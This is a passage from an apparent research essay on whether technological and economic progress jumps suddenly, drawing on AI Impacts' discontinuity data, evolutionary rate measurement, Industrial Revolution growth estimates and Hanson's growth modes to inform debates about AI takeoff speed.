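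Bensinger was right that we cannot learn from bridges whether his algorithm exists. Bridges are still evidence of how often engineers overlook a big improvement, but only if the engineers were looking for one. Cotra made this condition explicit when she said that, on Christiano's view, we should expect smooth progress in things many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in things almost nobody is trying to improve, such as how high people have flown.

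This condition removes several of the ten events. Few people were competing to build the largest possible ship, and height was a side effect of the Paris Gun's range. The superconductor is harder to dismiss, because physicists had been finding warmer superconductors since 1911 and a higher temperature was plainly desirable. But they thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin, and most of them had been working with metals, while the breakthrough came from a ceramic. Yudkowsky expects something similar in AI, with many people sharing a goal but few trying the approach that works.

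The condition can also be used to dismiss a jump after the fact, by deciding that nobody had really cared about the metric. To settle whether people had cared, somebody would have to record how much money or labour went into improving each metric, and only then check it for jumps. AI Impacts has not done this, and Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions still to answer.

### Old records, rough judgements and the unit of a year

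The oldest data are the least reliable. In Grace's source for building heights, the record rises from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, until the Pyramid of Djoser reaches 62.5 metres. She suspects that the 13-metre building, a Mesopotamian ziggurat, was about twice as tall counting the temple on top. Even with that correction, the pyramid came more than a thousand years earlier than either a linear or an exponential trend would predict. She expected further work to change many details but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

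Readers asked why AI Impacts had not worked with historians, who might also have found more cases outside Europe and North America. The team had sometimes asked experts to check its findings, but not to do any of the research. One researcher agreed that historians would probably be good at resolving some of the contradictions in the sources. For most technologies, the team had struggled to establish any trend before about 1700 or 1800.

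The team published its judgements about trends in a spreadsheet, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculations. The results give some reason to doubt those judgements. All ten trends that looked straight at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape. Irregular trends may really jump more often, but some of their jumps may exist only because no simple curve fitted the data.

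One reader questioned measuring jumps in years. In a slow-moving field, a modest improvement can equal a century of earlier progress. The intensity of the brightest lamps was growing by about half a percent a year before the 1940s, so a lamp 65% brighter than the last would be a hundred years ahead of the trend. For a metric that doubles every two years, a hundred-year jump requires about a million-billion-fold improvement. The reader suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technological progress instead, and suspected that AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that AI Impacts had found to be less than ten years ahead, would then count as a jump.

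The objection is important for AI, where many metrics grow quickly. If a metric doubles every year, a system has to be a thousand times better than the last to be ten years early. AI Impacts' method would therefore classify a sudden hundredfold improvement as ordinary progress. Years are still a sensible unit for measuring how much preparation time a jump took away. A system that arrives six years early gives its opponents six fewer years to prepare, even if the method classifies it as ordinary progress. But a threshold of ten years is too high for a field in which people can move from one kind of system to another in six.

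### Fifty technologies from a list

AI Impacts had searched for jumps, so Sempere tried to estimate how common they are among technologies not chosen for their abruptness. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged whether each had jumped, mostly after reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

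Wikipedia's editors were presumably not thinking about jumps when they made the list, so it avoids AI Impacts' main problem. But Sempere relied much more on his own impressions, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. He reasoned that if a third of his 12 passed AI Impacts' stricter tests, about 10% of technologies would have a large robust jump in their lifetime.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that it had also investigated eight of the 50 entries on Sempere's list. Sempere had listed seven of those as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three as large and robust, slightly more than the third Sempere had assumed. But some entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, and a jump in any of them would count, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere checked his data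 and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, although the broad ones had more medium-sized jumps.

In 2021 he cited his 24% figure in the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, where others had been using 5%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought 24% was reasonable for the chance that a field has a big jump at *some* time in its history, but the debate about takeoff concerned a jump at one particular time, when AI first reaches roughly human ability. Shah also pointed out that people had been working on AI for sixty years and had probably found many of the easy improvements, and he saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He thought these considerations would push his estimate well below 5%, before allowing for the chance that his reasoning was wrong.

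AI Impacts' rate gives an even lower figure of about 0.5% for the chance of a large robust jump in a given trend over a given five years, since its trends averaged about one such jump per thousand years. But one commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected that more than one metric matters for AI. An AI system might jump in reasoning, in writing code or in any other ability that would give its owner a strategic advantage. If there were a hundred such abilities, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump in those five years would be 39%. Real abilities are not independent, and nobody knows how many would matter, so using the historical rate to forecast AI requires first deciding which jumps would be dangerous.

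## How the length of the measuring interval changes the measured rate

A jump measured in years depends on the past rate of progress, and that rate depends on the *window*, the stretch of time over which someone calculates it. Suppose a metric stands at 10 for years, rises to 100 within a single year, and then stays there. The longer the window around that year, the slower the growth looks:

| Window containing the rise | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
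|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 900% | 216% | 58% | 26% |

The 26% figure comes from 10^(1/10) = 1.26, since ten years of 26% growth also multiply the metric by ten. Both 26% and 900% are correct. The first is enough for someone who only wants to know where the metric will stand after a decade, but someone who has to cope with the change while it happens needs the second. If the whole rise took place in one month, growth in that month would be equivalent to a trillionfold increase per year, although the metric would rise only tenfold that year.

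### Steady growth, random walks and bursts

How a measured rate varies with the window depends on the process behind it. The table shows this for four invented metrics, with rates in points per year, ignoring direction. The first metric rises by 1 point every year. The second takes a *random walk*, going up or down by 1 point each year on the toss of a coin. The third fluctuates around a fixed level, so that two readings typically differ by 1 point however far apart in time they are. The fourth rises by 100 points in one year of every century and does not change in the other years.

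| Window | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random walk (typical rate) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Fluctuation around a level (typical rate) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Bursts | 0 or 100 | 0 or 10 | 1 | 1 |

In a random walk, many of the steps cancel out. After n yearly steps of size 1, the squared distance from the start averages n, so the typical distance is √n and the rate over n years is √n/n, or 1/√n. For a metric that grows by percentages, the same results hold for its logarithm.

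On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the first three rows become straight lines with slopes of 0, −0.5 and −1. In *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001), the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich used these slopes to tell one process from another. They are only a rough guide for a single series, since a random walk he simulated gave a slope of −0.36 instead of −0.5.

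Bursts are easy to misread on such a graph. Zero has no logarithm, so windows without change drop out and only the rates of 100, 10 and 1 remain. Progress then seems to slow as the window lengthens, although the average over all windows of a given length, including those without change, is always 1 point per year.

### Rates of evolution

Biologists have studied this effect more closely than anyone else. They often measure the rate of evolution in *darwins*. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, per million years. In 1983 Gingerich compiled 521 rates of change in the size and shape of animals, measured over intervals from a year and a half to 350 million years. The typical values below are geometric means, and the last column is the rate multiplied by the interval.

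| Source | Rates | Typical interval | Typical rate in darwins | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory breeding | 8 | 3.7 years | 58,700 | 24% |
| Animals that colonised new places in recent centuries | 104 | 170 years | 370 | 6% |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 46 | 8,200 years | 3.7 | 3% |
| Fossils | 363 | 3.8 million years | 0.08 | 36% |

From the first row to the last, the interval grows about a millionfold and the rate falls by a factor of about 700,000, which gives a slope close to −1. The amount of change varies much less.

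Short-term rates cannot continue for long. Gingerich noted that his students were about a centimetre taller on average than his own generation, a difference of about half a percent, though he acknowledged that better nutrition might explain it. If each generation outgrew the last by the same percentage, people would be 250 metres tall after a thousand generations.

An experiment with mice shows that the slope can help distinguish steady change from fluctuation. The geneticist D. S. Falconer had bred mice for 23 generations, choosing the largest as parents in some lines, the smallest in others, and parents at random in the rest. Gingerich calculated rates over every possible interval. In the lines bred for large or small size, the slopes were −0.24 and −0.15, close to the slope of 0 that steady growth would give. In the lines without selection, the slope was −0.84. Studies of wild populations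 and fossils gave slopes of −1.05 and −1.02, as if most species had been fluctuating around a fixed size and shape.

### How much of the pattern is real

There is a basic objection to reading much into a slope of −1. A rate is an amount of change d divided by a time t, and

log(d/t) = log d − log t.

A rate is the amount of change, d, divided by the length of the interval, t, so the log of the rate is log d − log t. Plotting it against log t therefore puts log t on both axes. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval, the slope is −1. *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) points out that the slope for the rate is always the slope for the amount of change minus 1. The rate can rise with the interval only if change accelerates over time.

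Their most telling example is a set of 302 records of non-evolutionary change within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish, where the causes would be things like growing conditions or the removal of the largest fish. The slope was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1.

Measurement error can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person's weight never changes, but readings from their bathroom scale typically differ by half a kilogram. Two readings a year apart suggest a change of half a kilogram a year, but two readings a day apart suggest more than 180 kilograms a year. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that this accounts for nearly all of the pattern in biology. In their largest dataset, on body size, they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals. On average, a curve fitted to the shuffled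 data explained 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for a curve fitted to the real data.

This test shows that the amounts of change in those data had little to do with the lengths of the intervals, but it doesn't show why. Pure noise would give that result, but so would animals that really changed and then changed back. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in their review, *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*. Once arithmetic has explained the slope, biologists still have to explain why change doesn't build up over time, when many simple models of evolution predict that it should. Harmon and colleagues also consider whether evolution has been speeding up and we live in its fastest period, but they doubt it because short intervals give high rates in the distant past too.

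De Lisle and Svensson recommend looking at the amount of change directly. In 5,392 records of vertebrate body size, the amount of change did not grow with the interval up to about 70,000 years, but it did over longer intervals, so at least some of the long-term change is real. Across six data sets, they also found that the spread of time intervals alone explained 99.5% of the differences in how strongly rate and time were related, but that figure comes from only six data points and falls to 39% without the body-size data.

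Researchers still disagree about how many patterns the records contain. Hansen's *Three modes of evolution* (2024) reports that fossil changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and that on longer scales the slope moves towards the −1/2 of a random walk. According to De Lisle and Svensson, Hansen also proposed a slope near 0 over the shortest intervals. When they divided the body-size data into three stretches, they got slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, but a model with eight stretches fitted better than one with three. In both accounts, change builds up over the longest intervals and hardly at all over the middle ones.

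### Punctuated equilibrium and the Israelites' daily pace

Long before these statistical arguments, biologists disagreed about whether evolution was gradual. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed *punctuated equilibrium*, the theory that most species stay much the same for millions of years and that new species branch off in geologically brief episodes. This would explain why intermediate fossils are scarce, since a small, isolated population that changes quickly will leave few remains. Gould later said that "brief" meant at most 1% of the time a species then spends unchanged, or up to 50,000 years for a species that lasts five million.

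The biologist Richard Dawkins replied to Eldredge and Gould's theory of punctuated equilibrium in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). In the Bible, he noted, the Israelites take 40 years to travel about 200 miles from Egypt to the promised land, an average of 24 yards a day. They camped for long periods and walked at an ordinary pace in between. A historian who announced this as a revolutionary discovery would be refuting a view that nobody held, that they moved their tents 24 yards every day. Dawkins thought that Eldredge and Gould had done much the same, because even Darwin had not believed that evolution always went at one speed. In punctuated equilibrium, a population still changes a little with each generation, just as the Israelites still cover the ground on foot.

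Dawkins borrowed a calculation from the biologist G. Ledyard Stebbins to show how much gradual change can fit into a geologically short time. In the calculation, a mouse-sized animal of 40 grams evolves to the size of an elephant, 6 million grams, over 12,000 generations of five years each. Its descendants become 150,000 times heavier, but ln(150,000)/12,000 is about 0.001, so each generation is only about 0.1% heavier than the last, too small a difference for a biologist watching the animals to notice. The whole change takes 60,000 years, which is too short for most fossil deposits to record the stages.

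Whether a change looks sudden depends on how often it is measured. Ginzburg, in *Bimodality of evolutionary rates*, argued that evolution appears gradual when the time scale is too fine or too coarse, and shows two distinct speeds only in between. If a mouse species grows enormously over 60,000 years and then stays the same for five million, readings one generation apart show tiny changes, while readings 60,000 years apart show either a huge change or none. Readings hundreds of millions of years apart would each average many such bursts and pauses together.

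The word "gradual" caused some of the confusion. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes Darwin's sense, change in small steps between one generation and the next, from change at a slow, constant rate. Eldredge and Gould could deny that the rate was slow and constant without denying that change happened in small steps.

The dispute continued despite agreement on this. In *Did Darwin get it right*, an essay for the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith distinguished a minimum claim about the pattern in the fossil record, which fossils can test, from a maximum claim about causes. Gould had written that biologists could no longer explain the major trends in the history of life simply by adding up changes within local populations. If he was right, perfect knowledge of the change in every generation would still leave out something important,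 such as why some species split or die out more often than others.

Biologists also disagreed about why species stay the same. Gould favoured internal causes that keep an organism's form stable. Gingerich (2007) called this explanation mysterious in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, his review of Gould's book of the same name, and thought ordinary selection was enough. He estimated that today's largest and smallest mammals differ by about 100 standard deviations in body weight, or a thousand steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. If species took one such step per generation in a random direction, they would fill that range in about 65,000 generations. Mammals have had at least 10 million generations since the extinction of the dinosaurs, so for over 99% of that time they could only have moved around within the range.

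This explains why fast change and long stability can go together, but only if rates of change from one generation to the next are high. Gingerich inferred those rates partly by extending his graphs back to an interval of one generation, where measurement errors matter most. Falconer's selected mice changed by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations per generation, so such rates are possible, at least when a breeder picks the parents.

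Some critics suspected that Gould had once meant saltation, the idea of large changes in a single generation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett claimed that Gould had tried out the idea and then abandoned it. Gould called this and other criticisms false charges.

### Printing, one century at a time

The management scholar Daniel Levinthal has compared new technologies to new species, and measuring how fast either one changes raises similar problems. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) compares 573 rates of cultural change with 503 biological ones. The cultural average was about one and a half times the biological average, but this difference means little unless the rates were measured over similar intervals. In both culture and biology, a longer interval is more likely to average over reversals and periods of faster and slower change.

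Historical book production has been measured at very long intervals. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden of book production in Western Europe between 600 and 1800. Each figure is a total for the previous hundred years, with one figure per century up to 1500 and one every fifty years after that. Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press around the 1440s, so everything he changed in his lifetime falls between two readings.

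AI Impacts' usual method finds five jumps of more than ten years:

| Year of the reading | 900 | 1200 | 1300 | 1500 | 1550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of jump in years | 161 | 134 | 23 | 180 | 138 |

Three of the jumps came before printing, and the one in 900 was larger than the one in 1550. Long gaps between readings can easily produce such jumps. If output grows at twice its earlier rate for a century, it makes 200 years of progress in 100, which counts as a large jump of 100 years. With a reading every year, the same growth would appear as a hundred jumps of one year each, none of which would reach the ten-year minimum. AI Impacts warns that a hundred-year jump in data like these might not be noticeable from one year to the next.

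Totals for a whole century can also make a real jump look gradual. Suppose that yearly output suddenly rises from 1 book to 10 and stays there. The total for the previous hundred years rises from 100 to 190 after a decade, 550 after half a century, and 1,000 only after a full century. The totals for 1500 and 1550 also overlap, since both include the books produced from 1450 to 1500, so the last two jumps are not independent evidence.

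The effect of printing is clearer as a change in the growth rate. The number of books produced per century doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards. Annual growth rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%, enough to increase output fivefold in a century instead of nearly doubling it. Doubling times are also averages over a window, including those that researchers calculate for the length of tasks AI can complete. But the two for books are each based on several centuries of data rather than on the difference between two neighbouring points.

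The size of the change is less certain. The historians estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample of surviving ones, with many corrections. For printed books, they multiplied the number of known titles by cautious guesses at the number of copies of each, so the true totals were probably higher. The causes of growth may also have changed. Almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production per person was associated with the numbers of universities and monasteries and the growth of towns. After printing began, falling prices encouraged more people to buy books and learn to read, which made larger print runs worthwhile and lowered prices further.

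Prices could in principle show a sharper break, because they don't add up a century of output. But the English series has only 32 price quotations from before 1450. It shows one steep fall around 1350, possibly when paper began to replace parchment, and another after printing. Printing looks like a jump if the trend starts after the first fall, but it may only have continued a long decline if the trend starts earlier. In the Netherlands, prices fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, but there are no earlier figures for comparison.

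The labour needed to make each copy probably fell much more abruptly. By one estimate, printing cut the labour cost by a factor of about 340. AI Impacts wanted to track how many pages a worker could produce in an hour, which might have shown whether printing caused a sudden jump, but found no figures from the centuries before Gutenberg.

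## Whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden

Economists argued about sudden and gradual growth half a century before the debate about AI takeoff, and in nearly the same words. In 1956 the American economic historian W. W. Rostow claimed that countries pass into lasting growth within two or three decades, an interval he called the *take-off*. He thought a country grew only in limited bursts before its take-off, and that growth was its normal condition afterwards. *The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow, 1960) dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, those of France and the United States to the several decades before 1860, and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

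Rostow thought that investment might rise during the take-off from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. If an economy needs $3.50 of new buildings and equipment for each extra dollar of yearly output, a ratio Rostow used, then investing 5% of income gives growth of 5/3.5 = 1.4% a year, and investing 10% gives 2.9%. If the population also grows by 1.4% a year, income per person stays the same at the lower rate of investment and doubles in about fifty years at the higher rate.

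Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, replied at a conference in 1960 that in the countries with usable records, investment's share of income had not doubled during Rostow's take-offs, and output had not accelerated sharply. He also complained that the stages were hard to tell apart, since many signs of a take-off also appeared before and after it. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts later estimated that investment's share of income in Britain doubled over seventy years instead of twenty, from about 6% in 1760 to 8% in 1801 and 12% in 1831.

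Everett Hagen, in *Economic Structure and Economic Growth* (1959), suspected that growth usually began gradually and that take-offs looked sudden only because earlier statistics were missing. For example, if a country's output was first measured in 1850, its growth will seem to have begun then.

### Two sets of British figures

Kuznets, too, lacked good statistics for eighteenth-century Britain. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole assembled a much fuller set in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962), which showed growth accelerating sharply. In the 1980s Crafts and C. Knick Harley, at first working separately, found much slower growth.

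The table gives yearly growth in British output. The first row is Charles Feinstein's reworking of Deane and Cole's estimates, and the last comes from Crafts (2019), *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*. The periods differ slightly between rows, and two of the figures for 1760–1800 are averages of figures for shorter periods.

| Estimate | 1700–1760 | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
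|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, from Deane and Cole | – | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Crafts and Harley | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% | – |
| Crafts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The oldest figures show growth more than doubling around 1800 and then levelling off, much as Rostow would have expected, though about twenty years later. The newest show it rising slightly in every period. At the older rate of 2.7% a year, the economy would have grown by 122% in thirty years, but at the newer rate of 1.6% it grew by 62%. Much of that growth came from additional labour. Crafts estimates that output per hour of work rose by about 9% between 1800 and 1830, whereas the older figures had output per worker rising by 47%.

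Crafts explains that Deane and Cole used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output. The economist Walther Hoffmann's earlier index of industrial output exaggerated growth for a different reason. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) explain in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* that the available data covered only 56% of industry, and that Hoffmann scaled up every industry in the data to account for the rest. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the fastest-growing industries.

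Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew by about 7.2% a year and iron output by 3.4%. Suppose that each made up 6% of industry and that everything else grew by 1.2%. Total industrial growth would then be

0.06 × 7.2 + 0.06 × 3.4 + 0.88 × 1.2 = 1.7% a year.

With a weight of 12% each for cotton and iron, the answer would be 2.2%.

Rostow was partly right about Britain. In Crafts's figures, growth rose from 0.85% a year in 1760–1780 to 1.48% in 1780–1800, around the time Rostow chose. But that rise was less than half of what a doubling of investment should have brought, and growth rose by slightly more around 1830. Small differences between these estimates mean little, because the method alone can produce them. Broadberry and van Leeuwen put growth in 1801–1830 at 1.69% a year when they compared single years and 1.86% when they compared ten-year averages.

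### A fast industry in a slow economy

Cotton spinning did change suddenly. A hand spinner in eighteenth-century India needed about 50,000 hours to spin a hundred pounds of cotton. A worker with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule needed about 2,000 hours in 1780, and a worker with a power-assisted mule needed about 300 in the mid-1790s. The change had little effect on national output because cotton was still a small part of the economy.

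In the hypothetical economy below, a new industry starts with 1% of output and grows by 8% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 1%.

| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New industry | 1 | 5 | 22 | 101 |
| Everything else | 99 | 121 | 147 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 169 | 281 |
| Growth of the total over the next year | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

After forty years, the new industry is 22 times larger, but the whole economy still grows by less than 2% a year. Without the new industry, total output would have reached 149 instead of 169. The effect on the total is even smaller if the industry's prices fall as it expands, as cotton prices did, because its share of income then rises more slowly.

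The economic historian Joel Mokyr concluded from this kind of reasoning that a country whose structure changes as it grows cannot accelerate as suddenly as Rostow had imagined. His conclusion holds for industries that grow at rates like cotton's. But if the new industry in the table doubled every year, it would go from 1% to half of the economy in less than seven years, and total growth would accelerate sharply. Total growth lags behind the new industry's growth, but how far it lags depends on how fast the industry grows.

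Steam power took especially long to affect the total. Crafts estimates that between 1760 and 1830 it added 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. That comes to about 1% over the seventy years. Steam made its largest contribution only after 1850, once efficient high-pressure engines were common in factories and on railways.

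Some historians thought the revised figures missed part of the change. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that the indexes left out many innovative industries, such as glass, pottery and chemicals, and that small firms left few records. They also pointed out that when Crafts tested seven European countries for a lasting rise in industrial growth, he found one only in Britain and Hungary. Germany and Russia had clearly industrialised fast, so Berg and Hudson suspected that either the national figures were wrong or breaks in those figures were a poor guide to economic change.

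Peter Temin argued that industries other than cotton and iron had also improved, because Britain exported goods such as soap and pottery that it should otherwise have imported. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of trade in which a growing population and limited farmland made Britain import food and export many kinds of manufactured goods to pay for it. In 2014 Crafts accepted that industrial productivity had grown faster than he and others thought in the 1980s, because Britain already had more industry in the mid-eighteenth century than they had assumed, but his view of the economy as a whole changed little.

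The objections give more reason to be wary of the metric than to believe that national output jumped suddenly. Deane and Cole had also suspected, already in their own book, that national income figures risked "obscuring the significant factors" in the origins of growth.

### Mail coaches and railways

Economists also disagreed about whether the inventions themselves came suddenly. Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in English in 1934, defined development as a change to a new state that an economy could not reach "by infinitesimal steps" from the old one. His example was that adding mail coaches, however many, would never produce a railway.

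The historian Abbott Payson Usher thought that even great inventions built up from many small acts of insight. In his account, somebody notices an unmet need, the necessary materials and ideas come together, an insight solves the problem, and other people then revise the solution until it is practical. S. C. Gilfillan, who studied the history of ships, went further and described an invention as an accumulation of details with no definite beginning or end.

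The history of the railway fits Usher and Gilfillan's views better than Schumpeter's remark suggests. Horses had pulled coal wagons along wooden rails at English mines since about 1600. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on an ironworks' track in 1804. For several years after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, its regular passengers travelled in horse-drawn coaches on the rails. But Schumpeter was right that nobody produced a railway by adding mail coaches. Someone who recorded only the speed of coaches on roads would have missed all these steps and been surprised in 1830, when trains began to run between Liverpool and Manchester at nearly twice that speed.

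Mokyr combined both views in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). He called a radical new idea without clear precedent a *macroinvention*, and a small improvement to an existing technique a *microinvention*. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a macroinvention, but it burned so much coal that few people outside coal mines could afford to run it. By the 1830s, a long series of improvements had produced engines that did more than twenty times as much work per tonne of coal. Mokyr thought microinventions brought most of the gains in productivity but would eventually run out without new macroinventions to improve.

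Mokyr's distinction between macroinventions and microinventions is hard to use for forecasting. In 1712, Newcomen's engine was an expensive pump, and its importance became clear only after a century of microinventions. It also had precursors, including Denis Papin's experiments with a piston and steam in the 1690s, so people can disagree about how much precedent a macroinvention may have.

### A known technology in a new use

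In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) borrowed from punctuated equilibrium, the theory that new species branch off in brief episodes. He argued that the critical event in a sudden technological change is usually the application of an existing technology to a new use. The technology may hardly change at that moment, but it can then develop quickly in a new direction because its new users want different things from it and may have much more money to spend.

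His main example is wireless communication. In the late 1880s the physicist Heinrich Hertz built equipment to test the theory of electromagnetic waves, and it only had to work across a room. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment, with a better detector, to send messages in Morse code. His customers wanted to reach ships at sea, so range became the main goal. It rose from about two miles in 1895 to about 2,000 in 1902, doubling roughly every eight months.

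Engineers next tried to transmit speech. This required a continuous wave instead of bursts of sparks, so companies developed new transmitters and vacuum tubes. At first they sold wireless telephony for private conversations, and the fact that anyone could listen in was a drawback. In 1920 the manufacturer Westinghouse took advantage of it by broadcasting to the public from Pittsburgh. Its equipment was similar to what already existed, but the new audience wanted cheap receivers that were easy to use. By 1930 about 40% of American families owned a radio.

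The technology took more than thirty years to get from the laboratory to the home, then about ten to spread through American homes. A forecaster who followed Levinthal would pay less attention to laboratory breakthroughs and more to people trying familiar equipment on new problems. This might have helped predict the superconductors of the late 1980s, since French chemists had already made similar copper oxides without testing them for superconductivity. It would not have helped predict nuclear weapons, because nobody had used fission for anything before. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the first bombs followed in less than seven years.

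### Invention, first product and spread

Levinthal's example contains at least three time scales: the time from a discovery to a working device, from the device to a product people want, and from the first product to widespread use. The economist Paul David studied the third in 1990, when many people wondered why computers had not raised productivity. He compared computers to the electric motor.

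Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not provide half until around 1920. Many factories replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money.

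The gains came quickly once they began. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the 1910s and more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David linked about half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors. A technology can therefore spread slowly and still raise productivity suddenly. It can even slow growth at first, while firms pay for changes that have not yet made them more productive.

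In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguished between new AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption and spread of those products. They expected the economic effects to take decades even if methods improve quickly, because organisations and laws adapt slowly and people are careful where mistakes are dangerous. They used factory electrification as a precedent.

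The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that many professionals had already begun using AI without waiting for their institutions to reorganise, and that some of the most important effects do not require AI to spread through the economy. For example, a developer could use AI to speed up its own research while most firms were still deciding whether to buy the product.

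David's history is good evidence about how long it takes to rebuild a country's factories, but much weaker evidence about a single company that already has the computers it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about national productivity but wrong about how fast AI research will progress.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modeled two million years of estimated world output as three periods of exponential growth and used this history to forecast the next acceleration.

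| Growth mode | Became dominant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | About AD 1730 | 6.3 years |

The world economy grew about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If another growth mode brought a similar speedup, world output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought this "weakly" suggested that a new mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within a century.

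The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time used for industry. Hanson's figure of 6.3 years is the rate his fitted curve was still speeding up towards. World output has never doubled that quickly, which would require growth of more than 11% a year. With a doubling time of 15 years, which is close to the fastest on record, industry grew only about 60 times faster than farming, and the next mode would have a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Both versions rely on only two past transitions.

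Hanson also found that the transition from farming to industry was smoother than the one from hunting to farming, because industry and farming depended on each other, whereas farming replaced hunting. On this model, how sudden a transition to AI would be depends partly on whether AI replaces human work or still needs people to do some of it.

His table also shows how the Industrial Revolution could be both sudden and slow. The seventy years from 1760 to 1830 were less than a tenth of the time the economy took to double under farming. But someone born in Britain in 1760 would have had to live to 70 to see growth rise from about 0.7% a year to 1.6%.

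### Christiano's test on the historical record

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. He meant it to apply at other speeds too, so that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. The test can therefore be applied to the past by checking whether output ever doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or less.

Angus Maddison's estimates of world output give these growth rates for the industrial period:

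| Period | 1700–1820 | 1820–1870 | 1870–1913 | 1950–1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Doubling time in years | 133 | 74 | 33 | 14 |

The doubling time roughly halved at each stage. It would have had to fall to less than a quarter of its previous length to fail the test, so the Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff. But some of its greatest effects on power came before growth accelerated, or early in the acceleration. By 1700 European states already ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although world output was still growing slowly. A takeoff can therefore pass the test even if somebody gains a decisive advantage before people see faster growth.

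AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two periods, both long before the Industrial Revolution, in which output apparently doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. In the 15,000 years before that period, output had grown by only about a third of the amount needed to double.

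A third case came close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output then fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was only a recovery.

Of Hanson's two transitions, farming seems to have failed the test and industry passed it. The evidence that farming failed is much weaker than the evidence that industry passed, because nobody recorded the world's output in 4000 BC and economists have to multiply rough population estimates by assumed incomes. AI Impacts took its figures from a Wikipedia table based mostly on a series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and in May 2020 it flagged its spreadsheet as temporarily wrong. A modest error in one early estimate could remove one of the failures or create another.

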